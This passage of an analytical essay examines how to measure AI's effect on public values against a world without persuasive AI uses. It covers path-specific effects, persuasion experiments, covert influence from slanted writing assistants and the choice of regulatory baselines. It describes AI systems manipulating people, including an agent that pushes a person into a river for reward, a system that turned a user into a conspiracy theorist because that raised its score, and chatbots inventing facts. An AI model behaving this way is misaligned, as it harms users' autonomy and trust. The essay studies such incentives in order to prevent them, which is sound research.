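In the fourth comparison world, developers released the same AI systems on the same dates as in ours, but nobody uses them to persuade. For example, no political party uses a chatbot to talk voters into supporting its housing policy. People still ask chatbots for recipes, legal advice, and help with homework or a letter to a landlord.

To imagine this world, we have to change less history than for the other three. But we need a way to separate persuasive uses of AI from other uses, and some account of what would have happened to the other uses without the persuasive ones.

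### One route among several

AI can change public values through persuasion, but also through everyday advice, through the jobs it replaces and through the fortunes it creates. A path-specific effect is the part of a cause's effect that runs through one chosen route. If $P$ stands for persuasive uses of AI, $O$ for all its other uses and $V$ for the public values that result, the effect of persuasion is

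$$V(P,O)-V(0,O),$$

or values with both kinds of use minus values with the other uses alone.

In a hypothetical case, a temperance society runs a chatbot to argue against alcohol. Without any AI, 30 per cent of adults would think drinking is wrong, and this chatbot adds 6 points. Ordinary chatbots tend to advise against drinking when people ask about sleep or weight, and each weekly hour of ordinary use adds 2 points. People use ordinary chatbots for five hours a week, so the actual figure is $30+6+10=46$ per cent.

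If we remove the campaign and hold ordinary use at its actual five hours a week, the baseline is 40 per cent and persuasion accounts for 6 points. But the campaign may have been many people's first experience of a chatbot, and without it they might spend only two hours a week on ordinary use. The baseline would then be 34 per cent, and persuasion would account for 12 points.

Pearl's general definition makes this choice explicit. As Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, restate it, one draws an arrow from each factor to whatever it influences, and then selects the arrows along which a change may travel. The two answers differ over a single arrow, from persuasive uses to other uses. Someone who wants to know what the society's arguments did to people should leave that arrow out. A minister who wants to know what a ban on persuasive chatbots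 would have achieved should include it, because the ban would have reduced ordinary use as well. (If heavy users were also easier for the campaign to convince, the shares of the two kinds of use would overlap, and there would be more answers still.)

Farquhar and colleagues note that, outside the simplest cases, experiments cannot identify path-specific effects without further assumptions. For instance, to hold ordinary use at its actual level, we would need people who never encountered the campaign but use chatbots exactly as much as they would have if they had encountered it. Nobody can observe that amount for a particular person, so researchers can only assume that similar people would have responded alike.

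### Training an agent to ignore a route

Farquhar and colleagues use path-specific effects to design AI agents that have no incentive to manipulate anyone. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately interfering with it. A person's political beliefs may be an example.

The designer first separates the delicate part, $Z$, from everything else, and then picks a default action $\bar a$ and predicts how $Z$ would develop if the agent took it. During training, each action $a$ gets the score it would earn if $Z$ had followed that default course, whatever the action really does to it:

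$$\text{score}(a)=U\big(a,\,Z(\bar a)\big).$$

An action that pays only because it changes $Z$ therefore earns nothing extra.

In one test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him in and gets the 10 points. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent is scored as if he were still on the path, so the short way looks worthless and the agent takes the long one. If he falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way. It responds to changes in the delicate part of the world but has no reason to cause them.

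Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender system whose users become more interested in whatever topics it shows them. When they treated users' preferences as delicate, the system's recommendations changed those preferences more slowly, with little loss of accuracy. But even recommending topics at random changed preferences, because the simulated users became more interested in any topic they saw.

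The method removes the incentive to influence people, but not the influence itself. It is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and influences pull them in many directions. The designer must also know what influences what and be able to observe at least some of the delicate part, which is hard when it consists of beliefs.

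A world without persuasive uses of AI has the same limit. It excludes attempts to change people's values with AI, but still includes every change that AI causes as a side effect.

### What counts as a persuasive use

So far, a use of AI has counted as persuasive if whoever deployed the system wanted to change someone's beliefs, wishes or values. The temperance society's chatbot meets this definition even if it convinces nobody. But aims are often mixed. A phone company may want its assistant to solve customers' problems and also to make them think well of phone companies. A system may also behave as though it had an aim that no person had. The system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist did so because his conversion raised its score, although its makers may have wanted only satisfied users. Farquhar and colleagues treat such an incentive as a form of intention. If only human aims count,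 Bob's conversion remains part of the baseline.

One could instead define persuasive uses by technique. Philosophers commonly distinguish reasoned persuasion, which gives people considerations to weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement, but they disagree about what counts as manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argued in a 2019 article that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits people's weaknesses. Robert Noggle thinks it is an attempt to lead someone into a mistake, such as a false belief or an excessive emotion. On his view, manipulation need not be hidden, as when a mother openly exaggerates her loneliness to make her son feel guilty.

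If persuasive uses were defined by their effect, any use that changed someone's values would count as persuasive. Payroll software would count if a clerk who lost her job to it changed her mind about welfare. All the uses that affect values would then move into $P$, and $O$ would have no effect by definition. Using a world without persuasive AI as the baseline would give the same result as using a world with no AI at all.

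The three definitions sort the same cases differently.

| Use of AI | Persuasive by aim? | Manipulative by technique? | Persuasive by effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ministry's chatbot gives true facts about vaccines and convinces many people | Yes | No | Yes |
| A fraudster's chatbot poses as a grandson, but nobody believes it | Yes | Yes | No |
| A writing assistant happens to favour one side of an issue, and its users drift that way | No | Disputed | Yes |
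| Payroll software replaces a clerk, who changes her mind about welfare | No | No | Yes |

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act combines elements of all three. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines distinguish this from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

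The ministry's chatbot is therefore legal, and so is the temperance society's if it keeps to honest arguments. The writing assistant is probably legal too, although the words "or the effect" mean that a company can't escape the ban just by showing that it had no such objective. A world where everyone obeyed Article 5(1)(a) would still contain a lot of AI persuasion, so it is a different baseline from a world without persuasive uses.

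### How well deliberate persuasion works

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on deliberate AI persuasion. In them, 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. For each conversation, the researchers told the model which position to defend and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

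The most effective strategy was to supply facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues report in the preprint that this moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. In the first of the three experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

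The most persuasive models were often less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o focused on facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its checkable claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent when it used other strategies. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

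These results make it hard to define persuasive use by technique. The most persuasive strategy was giving people information, which a chatbot also does when someone asks how pensions work. A voter can in principle weigh each fact, as reasoned persuasion requires, but she may not be able to check two dozen of them during a short conversation.

Some of the same researchers also compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and had paid time for research, and the best persuaders could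 win up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed people's views compared with a control conversation.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

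The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to roughly the length and speed of a debater's writing. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and tied with the coached debaters. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

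Much of the effect on attitudes later disappeared. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, in a follow-up they had not preregistered. Among the 2,782 who answered the attitude questions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A lasting shift of two points could still matter in a close referendum.

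The control group in these experiments suits this baseline unusually well. Its members chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic, so the experiments compare a persuasive use of AI with another use of AI. For one person and one conversation, that is nearly the comparison the formula requires.

To judge the effect on a whole society, we also need to know what would replace AI persuasion. If canvassers would have talked to all the same people, AI adds only the difference, which is 5.6 points right after the conversation and 1.5 points months later. If nobody would have talked to them, it adds the full 12.9 and 1.9 points. For a campaign that could never afford that many canvassers, the effect is probably closer to the second pair of figures. But participants in the experiments were paid, and most voters may not want to spend a quarter of an hour arguing with a chatbot. Rival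 campaigns could also offset each other. If two parties' chatbots are equally persuasive, removing both may leave average opinion unchanged, while removing only one would shift it a lot.

People also resist persuasion more when they distrust its source. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, told ChatGPT to be truthful and had it try to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Of the participants who received no warning, 34 per cent gave up the belief altogether, compared with 22 per cent of those who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warned participants changed their opinions 28 per cent less on average, and they wrote more and argued back more.

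The same warning made participants somewhat less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. If campaign chatbots give AI a partisan reputation, persuasion could therefore reduce other uses of AI as well as increase them. In the temperance example, people who distrust chatbots because of the campaign might have used them for seven hours a week without it, instead of five. The baseline would then be 44 per cent, and the campaign would account for only 2 points.

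### Influence that nobody aimed at

A person can also pick up an opinion from an AI system while using it for something else. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reported the first experiment to show this with a writing assistant. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, while others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had secretly set to favour one side.

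People with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue in its favour as those who wrote alone. When asked afterwards for their own opinion, 45 per cent of them called social media good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The assistant that criticised social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Few people noticed the bias, and even when the assistant contradicted their views, only 30 per cent said its suggestions were unbalanced.

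Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion" and point out that a language model may be "opinionated by accident". They made their own model opinionated on purpose, so the experiment shows what a strong slant can do, not how slanted the assistants people normally use are. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with such assistants, argues that even apparently neutral models have political and moral biases. AI edits also shift people's posts on contested topics even though the models were told to keep the writer's meaning, which also suggests such biases.

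*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, confirmed in two later experiments with 2,582 people that slanted suggestions can change opinions. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of its bias. The issues included the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be able to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered the work when it appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the effect was no smaller when the researchers warned participants about the bias or explained it afterwards.

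Warnings did reduce the effect of ChatGPT's open arguments in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the warnings, issues and participants differed. But people plausibly find it easier to resist an argument than a suggestion for finishing their own sentence. If so, a baseline without persuasive uses still includes some of the influence that people are least able to resist.

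People may even regard AI-assisted text as their own opinion. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers wrote a paragraph stating their view, then edited an AI version of it until they were satisfied. They preferred the AI version in 63 per cent of cases. In about half of those cases, they said it expressed their opinion better than their own paragraph.

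An AI system can affect people's judgments without offering any arguments. In one experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an algorithm's answer. They changed their minds about a third of the time when the algorithm disagreed with them, and hardly ever when it agreed. The experiment tested perception rather than values, but it shows how readily people defer to an answer given without reasons.

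Chatbots that give advice are more relevant to values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to screen about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They found severe potential for users to form false beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, to adopt value judgements that weren't really their own in about one in 2,100, and to act against their own values in about one in 6,000. The rates were higher when people talked about their relationships. For example, a user might describe a quarrel and ask who was right, and Claude would judge the partner's character after hearing only one side. Some users asked Claude to write their messages to a partner or relative, and apparently sent them word for word.

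Nobody had to set out to turn these users against their partners. The users often asked for the verdict, and they tended to rate such conversations more highly than others. The study measured potential for harm in transcripts, so it can't show how often users' values changed, or what a sister or friend would have said instead. Severe potential distortions of value judgement were rare, at one in 2,100 conversations, but at that rate a chatbot that held ten million conversations a day would produce almost 4,800 of them daily.

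Ordinary help may also affect values by being reliable. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, people use an assistant more when its record of their values more closely matches the values they hold. This can create what they call a trust trap, in which the assistant's record and the user's values stay close to each other while both fall behind a changing world. The close match keeps the user coming back to the assistant, which keeps pulling her towards her past values. Because the assistant never tries to persuade her, this effect would remain in full in a world without persuasive uses of AI.

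### A moral verdict in the baseline

The main argument for this baseline is that it isolates the influence people object to. Most of us don't mind picking up a turn of phrase from a neighbour, but we do mind finding out that he has spent months trying to persuade us. If AI changes people's values only as a neighbour's company does, holding this against the technology may seem odd. The baseline is also practical, because a company can forbid campaigning in its terms of use without withdrawing its chatbot, whereas no company can create a world in which AI never existed.

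The objection is that the answer to a causal question should not depend on what we disapprove of. Imagine two companies that sell identical writing assistants, each of which turns 5 per cent of its users against zoos. At the first company, an engineer who hates zoos slanted the assistant deliberately. At the second, the slant came from the training data and nobody noticed it. By this baseline, AI turned 5 per cent of the first company's users against zoos and none of the second's, although both groups saw the same suggestions and changed their minds in the same way.

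The philosopher Robert Nozick dealt with a related problem in his 1969 essay *Coercion*, where he tried to separate threats from offers. Roughly, a threat makes the consequences of refusing worse than they would have been in the expected course of events, and an offer makes the consequences of accepting better. But "expected" can mean what we predict will happen or what morality requires. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he will skip the next day's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with the predicted course, in which the beatings continue, but a threat compared with the morally required course, in which nobody beats the slave.

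The same ambiguity can reverse a verdict about AI. If a company's chatbot has praised gambling for years and the company then halves the slant, the new chatbot may make users warier of gambling than they would have been on the predicted course, in which the slant continues. But it still makes them keener to gamble than they would have been if the company had never slanted the chatbot's answers, which it arguably should not have done.

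Nozick did not think that what morality requires is always the right baseline. In another example, an addict's usual dealer refuses money and demands that he beat someone up in return for the drugs. This looks like a threat, because the addict expected to buy the drugs as usual. Judged against what morality requires, it would be an offer, because the dealer presumably should not supply drugs at all. Nozick suggested that when the expected course of events differs from the morally required one, the relevant baseline may be whichever the person prefers. This is harder to apply to AI persuasion, which may have changed what people prefer.

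A baseline that removes every persuasive use resembles the morally expected course only for someone who thinks nobody should use AI to persuade. Others would remove only manipulation. If 4 of the temperance society's 6 points came from true facts about alcohol and 2 from invented horror stories, they would attribute only the 2 to AI persuasion. This narrower baseline requires judging which persuasion is wrong before measuring its effect. The result can't be evidence that AI's influence on values is mostly wrongful, because the baseline counts only wrongful influence.

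The philosopher G. A. Cohen made a similar objection to definitions of freedom that count only unjust interference. Under those definitions, a murderer whom a court has justly imprisoned is not unfree. Likewise, if the baseline includes all honest persuasion, a ministry's honest chatbot would count as having changed nobody's mind about vaccines, even if it convinced a million people.

Some philosophers reply that causal judgements depend on norms anyway. If a gardener goes on holiday and the roses die, we say that his failure to water them killed them. We don't say this of the King, who didn't water them either, because it was never his job. In an experiment published in 2008, Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser told people about a professor and an administrative assistant who each took a pen from a receptionist's desk, although only assistants were allowed to. The receptionist later had no pen to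 take a message with, and people mostly said the professor had caused the problem.

This reply is right that some moral judgement is unavoidable. Farquhar and colleagues accept that deciding which parts of the world are delicate is an ethical choice, even in engineering. But judging which cause matters need not change the measurement, just as the professor and the assistant each took one pen, whatever the office rules were.

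It is therefore better to define persuasive use by its aim than by whether it is wrong. We may study persuasion because we object to it, but whether the engineer wanted people to dislike zoos is a question of fact, and so is how many people came to dislike zoos as a result. People who disagree about the ethics of persuasion can then agree on the figures. For the two writing assistants, an honest report would attribute five points to persuasion at the first company and none at the second. It would add that the second company's assistant shifted its users' views by the same amount, though nobody intended it to.

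## One value change judged against all four worlds

In a hypothetical country, pollsters ask adults every year whether it is wrong to smack a child. The share who say it is wrong rises from 50 per cent in 2022 to 65 per cent in 2032.

Younger parents have been replacing older ones for decades, which adds half a point a year and accounts for 5 points of this rise by 2032. AI added the other 10. Parents ask chatbots what to do about tantrums, and the chatbots suggest a quiet corner rather than a slap. A children's charity also runs a chatbot that argues with people who defend smacking. The charity's campaign alone would have added 2 points, and all other uses of AI alone would have added 6. Together they added 10, because parents who have just got through a tantrum without a slap are more willing to listen to the charity. After 2032 AI adds nothing more, but younger parents keep replacing older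 ones, so support reaches 70 per cent in 2042.

### The baselines side by side

The answers differ even though we know all the figures here, which nobody would in a real country. The table gives support in per cent and changes in percentage points.

| Comparison world | Support there in 2032 | AI-caused change by 2032 | AI-caused change by 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI never invented, nothing in its place | 55 | 10 | 10 |
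| AI never invented, parents ring a helpline | 58 | 7 | 7 |
| AI a decade later | 55 | 10 | 0 |
| Different systems that add 7 points | 62 | 3 | 3 |
| Different systems that lower support by 3 points | 52 | 13 | 13 |
| No persuasive uses of AI | 61 | 4 | 4 |

The helpline is a substitute for AI. Its nurses give much the same advice as the chatbots but reach fewer parents, so it adds 3 points by 2032 and none later. If it would have existed in a world without AI, it would presumably also have existed while people waited for a delayed AI, and the third row's figures for 2032 would then be 58 and 7.

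In the third row, chatbots arrive in 2032 and have the same effect over the next ten years as the actual ones had over the previous ten. Both histories reach 70 per cent by 2042, so the difference between them is zero and AI's earlier arrival only hastened the change. But that zero doesn't count the effect on children in the years between. A girl who was four in 2030 may have been smacked many fewer times because AI came when it did.

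One of the two rival systems recommends the quiet corner a little less often than the actual chatbots do. The other tells parents that discipline is their own business, and many of them become more comfortable with smacking.

### Shares that overlap

Without the charity's campaign, support would be 61 per cent, so persuasion accounts for 4 points. If the campaign had gone ahead but nobody had used AI for anything else, support would be 57 per cent, so the other uses account for 8 points. These effects add up to 12 points, although AI raised support by only 10 in total.

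The arithmetic is correct. Two of the ten points needed both kinds of use, so they disappear whichever kind we remove, and each share includes them:

$$4=2+2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 8=6+2.$$

If we instead add each kind of use to a world without AI, we get 2 and 6 points, and neither figure includes the two shared points.

Health researchers often face this problem. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, give the example of a worldwide study that attributed 39.1 per cent of deaths from oesophageal cancer to smoking, 31.8 to alcohol, 19.0 to eating too little fruit, 18.6 to high body mass and 7.3 to chewing tobacco. These shares add up to 115.8 per cent, even without counting other causes.

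They address this by listing the overlap separately. Among men in Taiwan, they attribute 19.7 per cent of oral cancer deaths to smoking alone, 18.5 per cent to chewing betel quid (a stimulant made with areca nut) alone, 27.1 per cent to both together and 34.7 per cent to neither. These figures add up to 100. But a health minister still needs the overlapping share, because ending betel chewing would prevent both the 18.5 and the 27.1 per cent.

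The same method divides the 15-point rise in the smacking example into 5 points from ordinary change, 2 from persuasion alone, 6 from other uses alone and 2 from the combination. It assumes that neither cause ever works against the result, which may be false for AI. Suppose the campaign had annoyed parents so much that they took less notice of chatbots in general, and all uses together added only 6 points. Removing the campaign would then change nothing, and removing the other uses would lower the rise by 4 points, so the shares would add up to less than the total.

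We could also split the two shared points equally, attributing 3 points to persuasion and 7 to the other uses. This may be a fair way to divide the points, but removing persuasion would not change support by 3 points.

Shares from separate studies can add up to more than the joint share, even when nobody has more than one exposure. In an example from *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, a fifth of people have an exposure that doubles their risk, three tenths have another that triples it, and nobody has both. Calculated separately, the two shares are 16.7 and 37.5 per cent, which add up to 54.2, but the exposures jointly cause only about 44 per cent of the cases. Each separate calculation counts people with the other exposure as unexposed, so it divides by too few cases.

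### A verdict that flips

Now suppose the country has a rule that family-advice chatbots may tell parents outright that smacking is wrong only if at least 60 per cent of the public would think so "without AI's influence". The rule is meant to prevent Großmann's performative target shift, in which AI changes its own target. Actual support in 2032 is 65 per cent, so the chatbots could adopt the norm if the rule relied on an ordinary poll.

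If "without AI's influence" means that nobody invented AI, support would be 55 per cent, or 58 with the helpline, and the chatbots have to wait. They also have to wait if it means that AI came a decade later. If it means that nobody used AI to persuade, support would be 61 per cent and they can go ahead. If it means that developers had released different systems, they can go ahead with the first rival, where support would be 62 per cent, but have to wait with the second, where it would be 52.

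At half a point a year, a world with neither AI nor a helpline does not reach 60 per cent until 2042, so the choice of baseline determines what chatbots tell parents for ten years.

Some readings of the rule fit its purpose better than others. If regulators fear that AI systems will create support for the systems' own norms, a rival system is a poor comparison, because 7 of its 62 points also came from AI. A company could pass the test by naming a competitor whose chatbot pushes the public in the same direction. The baseline without persuasive uses doesn't count 6 points that came from AI, which makes sense only if the regulators object to campaigning and not to ordinary advice.

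### Which question each baseline answers

Epidemiologists include the choice of comparison in their formulas. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* calculates the share of an illness that smoking causes as

$$\frac{\int RR(x)\,P(x)\,dx-\int RR(x)\,P'(x)\,dx}{\int RR(x)\,P(x)\,dx}.$$

Here $x$ is how much someone smokes and $RR(x)$ is the relative risk of illness at that level. $P(x)$ describes how much people actually smoke, and $P'(x)$ describes how much they would smoke in the alternative the researcher chooses. Often the alternative is that nobody smokes, but to estimate the effect of a tobacco tax, the researcher should use the smoking that would remain after the tax.

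A historian who asks how much AI as a whole has changed opinion on smacking should compare our world with the one in which nobody invented AI. Her answer is a change of 10 points, or 7 if parents in that world would still have had the helpline.

To learn what a ten-year pause from 2022 would have done, we need to use the world with delayed AI as the baseline and follow it for more than ten years. The pause would have held support back by up to 10 points, and the gap would have closed by 2042. A pause that began in 2032 would not change support for this norm, because AI will have had its full effect on it by then.

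The developers of the actual chatbots are responsible for choosing one design over another, so they should be compared with developers who released a different design. Their choice added 3 points if the alternative was the first rival and 13 if it was the second. The company's records may show which alternative it considered.

A regulator who wants to know how much the charity's campaign changed opinion needs the world without persuasive uses of AI as the baseline. Against that baseline the change is 4 points, which is a path-specific effect because the comparison holds all other uses of AI fixed.

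People can easily use a correct figure to answer the wrong question. A minister who has read that AI raised support by 10 points might think that a ban on persuasive chatbots would have kept support at 55 per cent, when it would have reached 61. Similarly, the company can't cite its 3 points as evidence that AI has hardly affected how people bring up their children.

### When baselines agree

For 2032, the world without AI and the world with delayed AI both give an effect of 10 points, but neither result independently confirms the other, because the two histories are identical until the delayed AI arrives. Suppose a medical report in 2023 turned many people against smacking, so that ordinary change was 0.9 points a year. Both baselines would then be 59 per cent, and the effect of AI would be 6 points in both comparisons. Someone who assumed half a point a year would get 10 points from both,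 which is 4 points too high.

García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026), in *Identification multiplicity across study designs*, explain why agreement can't reveal this kind of error. Suppose several analyses try to measure the same effect. If analysis $j$ gives the result $\psi_j$ and its error is $b_j$, two results differ by

$$\psi_j-\psi_k=b_j-b_k.$$

An error shared by both analyses doesn't change the difference between their results, and collecting more data doesn't help reveal it. Agreement is therefore evidence about the assumptions on which the analyses differ, but not about the ones they share.

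Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods could fail for different reasons. One team might estimate the figure for a world without AI by projecting the old trend, and another by looking at a neighbouring country where few people use chatbots. If both arrive at 55 per cent, it is less likely that the trend would have changed without AI or that the neighbour is unusual.

Two estimates that disagree can still be useful if we know the direction of their errors. The trend may put the baseline too low because attitudes were already changing faster, and the neighbour may put it too high because some chatbot advice crosses the border. If so, and the estimates are 55 and 58, the true baseline lies between them, and AI's effect is between 7 and 10 points.

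Every row of the table shows a positive effect by 2032, so people who disagree about the right comparison could still agree that AI raised support for the norm, though not on how much. But this holds only for the worlds in the table. Compared with a rival chatbot that would have added 12 points, the actual chatbots lowered support by 2.

Two teams can report different effects and both be right if they use different baselines. For example, one might compare the country with a world without AI and report 10 points, while the other compares it with a rival system and reports 3. But if both compare it with the same world without AI and report 10 and 8, at least one of them is wrong. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers who analyse the same data in many ways report how much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what causes what,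 and how much from the statistical model.

### Why an average answers none of the questions

The six effects for 2032 average about 7.8 points, but that average isn't the effect of AI compared with any one of the six worlds. It also depends on how many versions of each world we happen to list. Without the second rival system, it drops to 6.8.

*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) requires results to concern the same quantity, or comparable ones, before anyone summarises them together. *E-Values For Multiplicity Control In Multiverse Analysis* (2026) uses pay as an example. The pay gap between men and women across a whole workforce may partly reflect different careers, while a gap between men and women with the same job and education suggests discrimination, so an average of the two has no natural interpretation.

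Giving more weight to the more precise estimates can make matters worse. Researchers can measure persuasion in randomised trials, but estimating what would have happened in a world without AI takes much more guesswork. Suppose the estimate of 4 points for persuasion has a standard error of 0.5, and the estimate of 10 for AI as a whole has a standard error of 5. The usual method weights each estimate by one over its squared standard error, which gives an average of 4.06. The average is almost the same as the persuasion estimate only because persuasion is easier to study.

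Averaging does make sense when we are unsure of the answer to a single question. If the historian thinks there was an even chance that someone would have set up the helpline, her expected baseline is 56.5 per cent, and the expected effect of AI is 8.5 points. The weights are then her probabilities for each version of the same world.

### Caused by AI and illegitimate

None of these figures shows whether AI's influence was good or bad. For example, a father might smack his daughter, as his own father smacked him. He asks a chatbot why she keeps hitting her brother. The chatbot says that smacking may make children more aggressive, names some studies and suggests alternatives. He reads two of the studies, follows the advice for a month, and finds that it works. A year later he thinks smacking is wrong and is glad he changed his mind. If nobody had invented AI, he would still be smacking her.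 AI therefore caused the change, but nothing about it seems illegitimate.

Whether a change in values is legitimate depends at least partly on how it came about. *Constructive Alignment* asks, among other things, whether people endorse the change on reflection, whether it has a sound basis in evidence, and whether there are limits on manipulation. The father's case seems to pass. The paper also notes that schools and public health services deliberately shape people's preferences, and that many people accept this as part of these institutions' job.

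A change can also be bad when AI had nothing to do with it. Suppose that without chatbots, many people would have watched a television preacher who frightened them into believing that children need beatings. Support for the norm might then have been only 45 per cent in 2032. That would be the correct baseline, and AI would have raised support by 20 points. But the absence of AI would not have given the preacher's viewers better reasons for their opinion.

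According to *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the second danger with Charlie, a man who uses a therapy chatbot that its developers trained on his initial preferences. If he approved of unhealthy ways of thinking at that time, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. He would then have good reason to object even though his values haven't changed.

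Carroll and colleagues also propose a test that uses a baseline without treating it as an ideal. They call a system's behaviour "unambiguously desirable" if every version of the person who could result, changed or unchanged, would like it at least as much as the system doing nothing. The chatbot's behaviour might pass this test with the father, because he wanted his daughter to stop hitting her brother both before and after he changed his mind. It might fail with a man who believes in smacking on principle, because his present self would rather the chatbot kept quiet. The test is very strict, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many cases only doing nothing would pass.

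This also affects the 60 per cent rule. If regulators use the world without AI, they disregard all ten points, including the father's change of mind. If three of the ten points came from statistics that chatbots made up, and regulators excluded only those, they would get 62 per cent and let the chatbots adopt the norm. But they would first have to find out what changed people's minds.

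## Who gets to choose the comparison world

A law might let chatbots tell parents that smacking is wrong only if enough people would think so "without AI's influence." Someone would then have to decide which world that phrase refers to. The decision can determine whether chatbots are allowed to say this, so people with a stake in the outcome will want to make that choice.

Three people could use the figures for that imaginary country to describe the same ten years very differently without saying anything false. The company behind the most popular chatbot compares it with a rival's similar product and reports that its chatbot changed opinion by 3 points. A critic of the company imagines that nobody invented AI and nothing took its place, and reports a change of 10 points. A campaigner who is delighted that fewer parents smack their children says AI only sped up a change that was coming anyway,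 so by 2042 it will have made no difference. Each comparison is reasonable, but each person could guess which one would give the answer they wanted.

A dispute of this kind reached California's Supreme Court in 2010. ConocoPhillips wanted to alter an oil refinery near Los Angeles, which would make its boilers burn more fuel. The regional air-quality agency compared the new emissions with what the boilers would emit if they all ran at the maximum their permits allowed, so the project seemed to add little. The boilers didn't normally all run at the maximum at once, and the court required a comparison with the refinery's actual emissions. Aviation & Airport Development Law's *The California Supreme Court Clarifies Environmental Review Baselines* (2010) discusses this ruling alongside an older federal case about relicensing hydroelectric dams. Conservation groups in that case wanted to compare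 the river with what it would have been if the dams had never existed. The judges called this a "theoretical reconstruction" and used the river as it was, dams included. Both courts used actual conditions as the baseline, which made the refinery project look more harmful than the agency's baseline did and the dams look less harmful than the conservation groups' baseline would have.

### The candidates

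AI developers know the most about their own systems. They have the usage records, can withhold a feature from some users to see what happens, and may have notes on the designs they rejected. They also have the most obvious interest in finding a small effect. A company can get that result by comparing its system with a rival's that does much the same. The marginal risk clauses in some safety frameworks allow this kind of comparison for other dangers. Even an honest developer may make this mistake out of habit, because engineers usually test a new version of a product against the previous one. That test misses any effect on the public that both versions share.

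Developers can ask the public to help choose the comparison world. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, describe an exercise of this kind as the only step they could find towards letting the public write such principles, and note that it included only people from the United States. A company that held a similar vote on comparison worlds would still decide which worlds people could vote on.

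Regulators and courts already have to judge what would have happened otherwise and give reasons that others can challenge. But an agency that wants a new rule benefits from a baseline that makes the rule look worthwhile, and a government that wants fewer rules has the opposite incentive. Regulators also make mistakes. The Mercatus Center, an American research institute that tends to favour lighter regulation, graded the baselines in 72 regulatory analyses from 2008 to 2010, and the average grade was 2.4 out of 5. Fifteen analyses gave no evidence for their baseline, and another four had no baseline or an unclear one. These grades are old, but predicting what the public would have valued without AI is probably harder than most of what those agencies had to predict.

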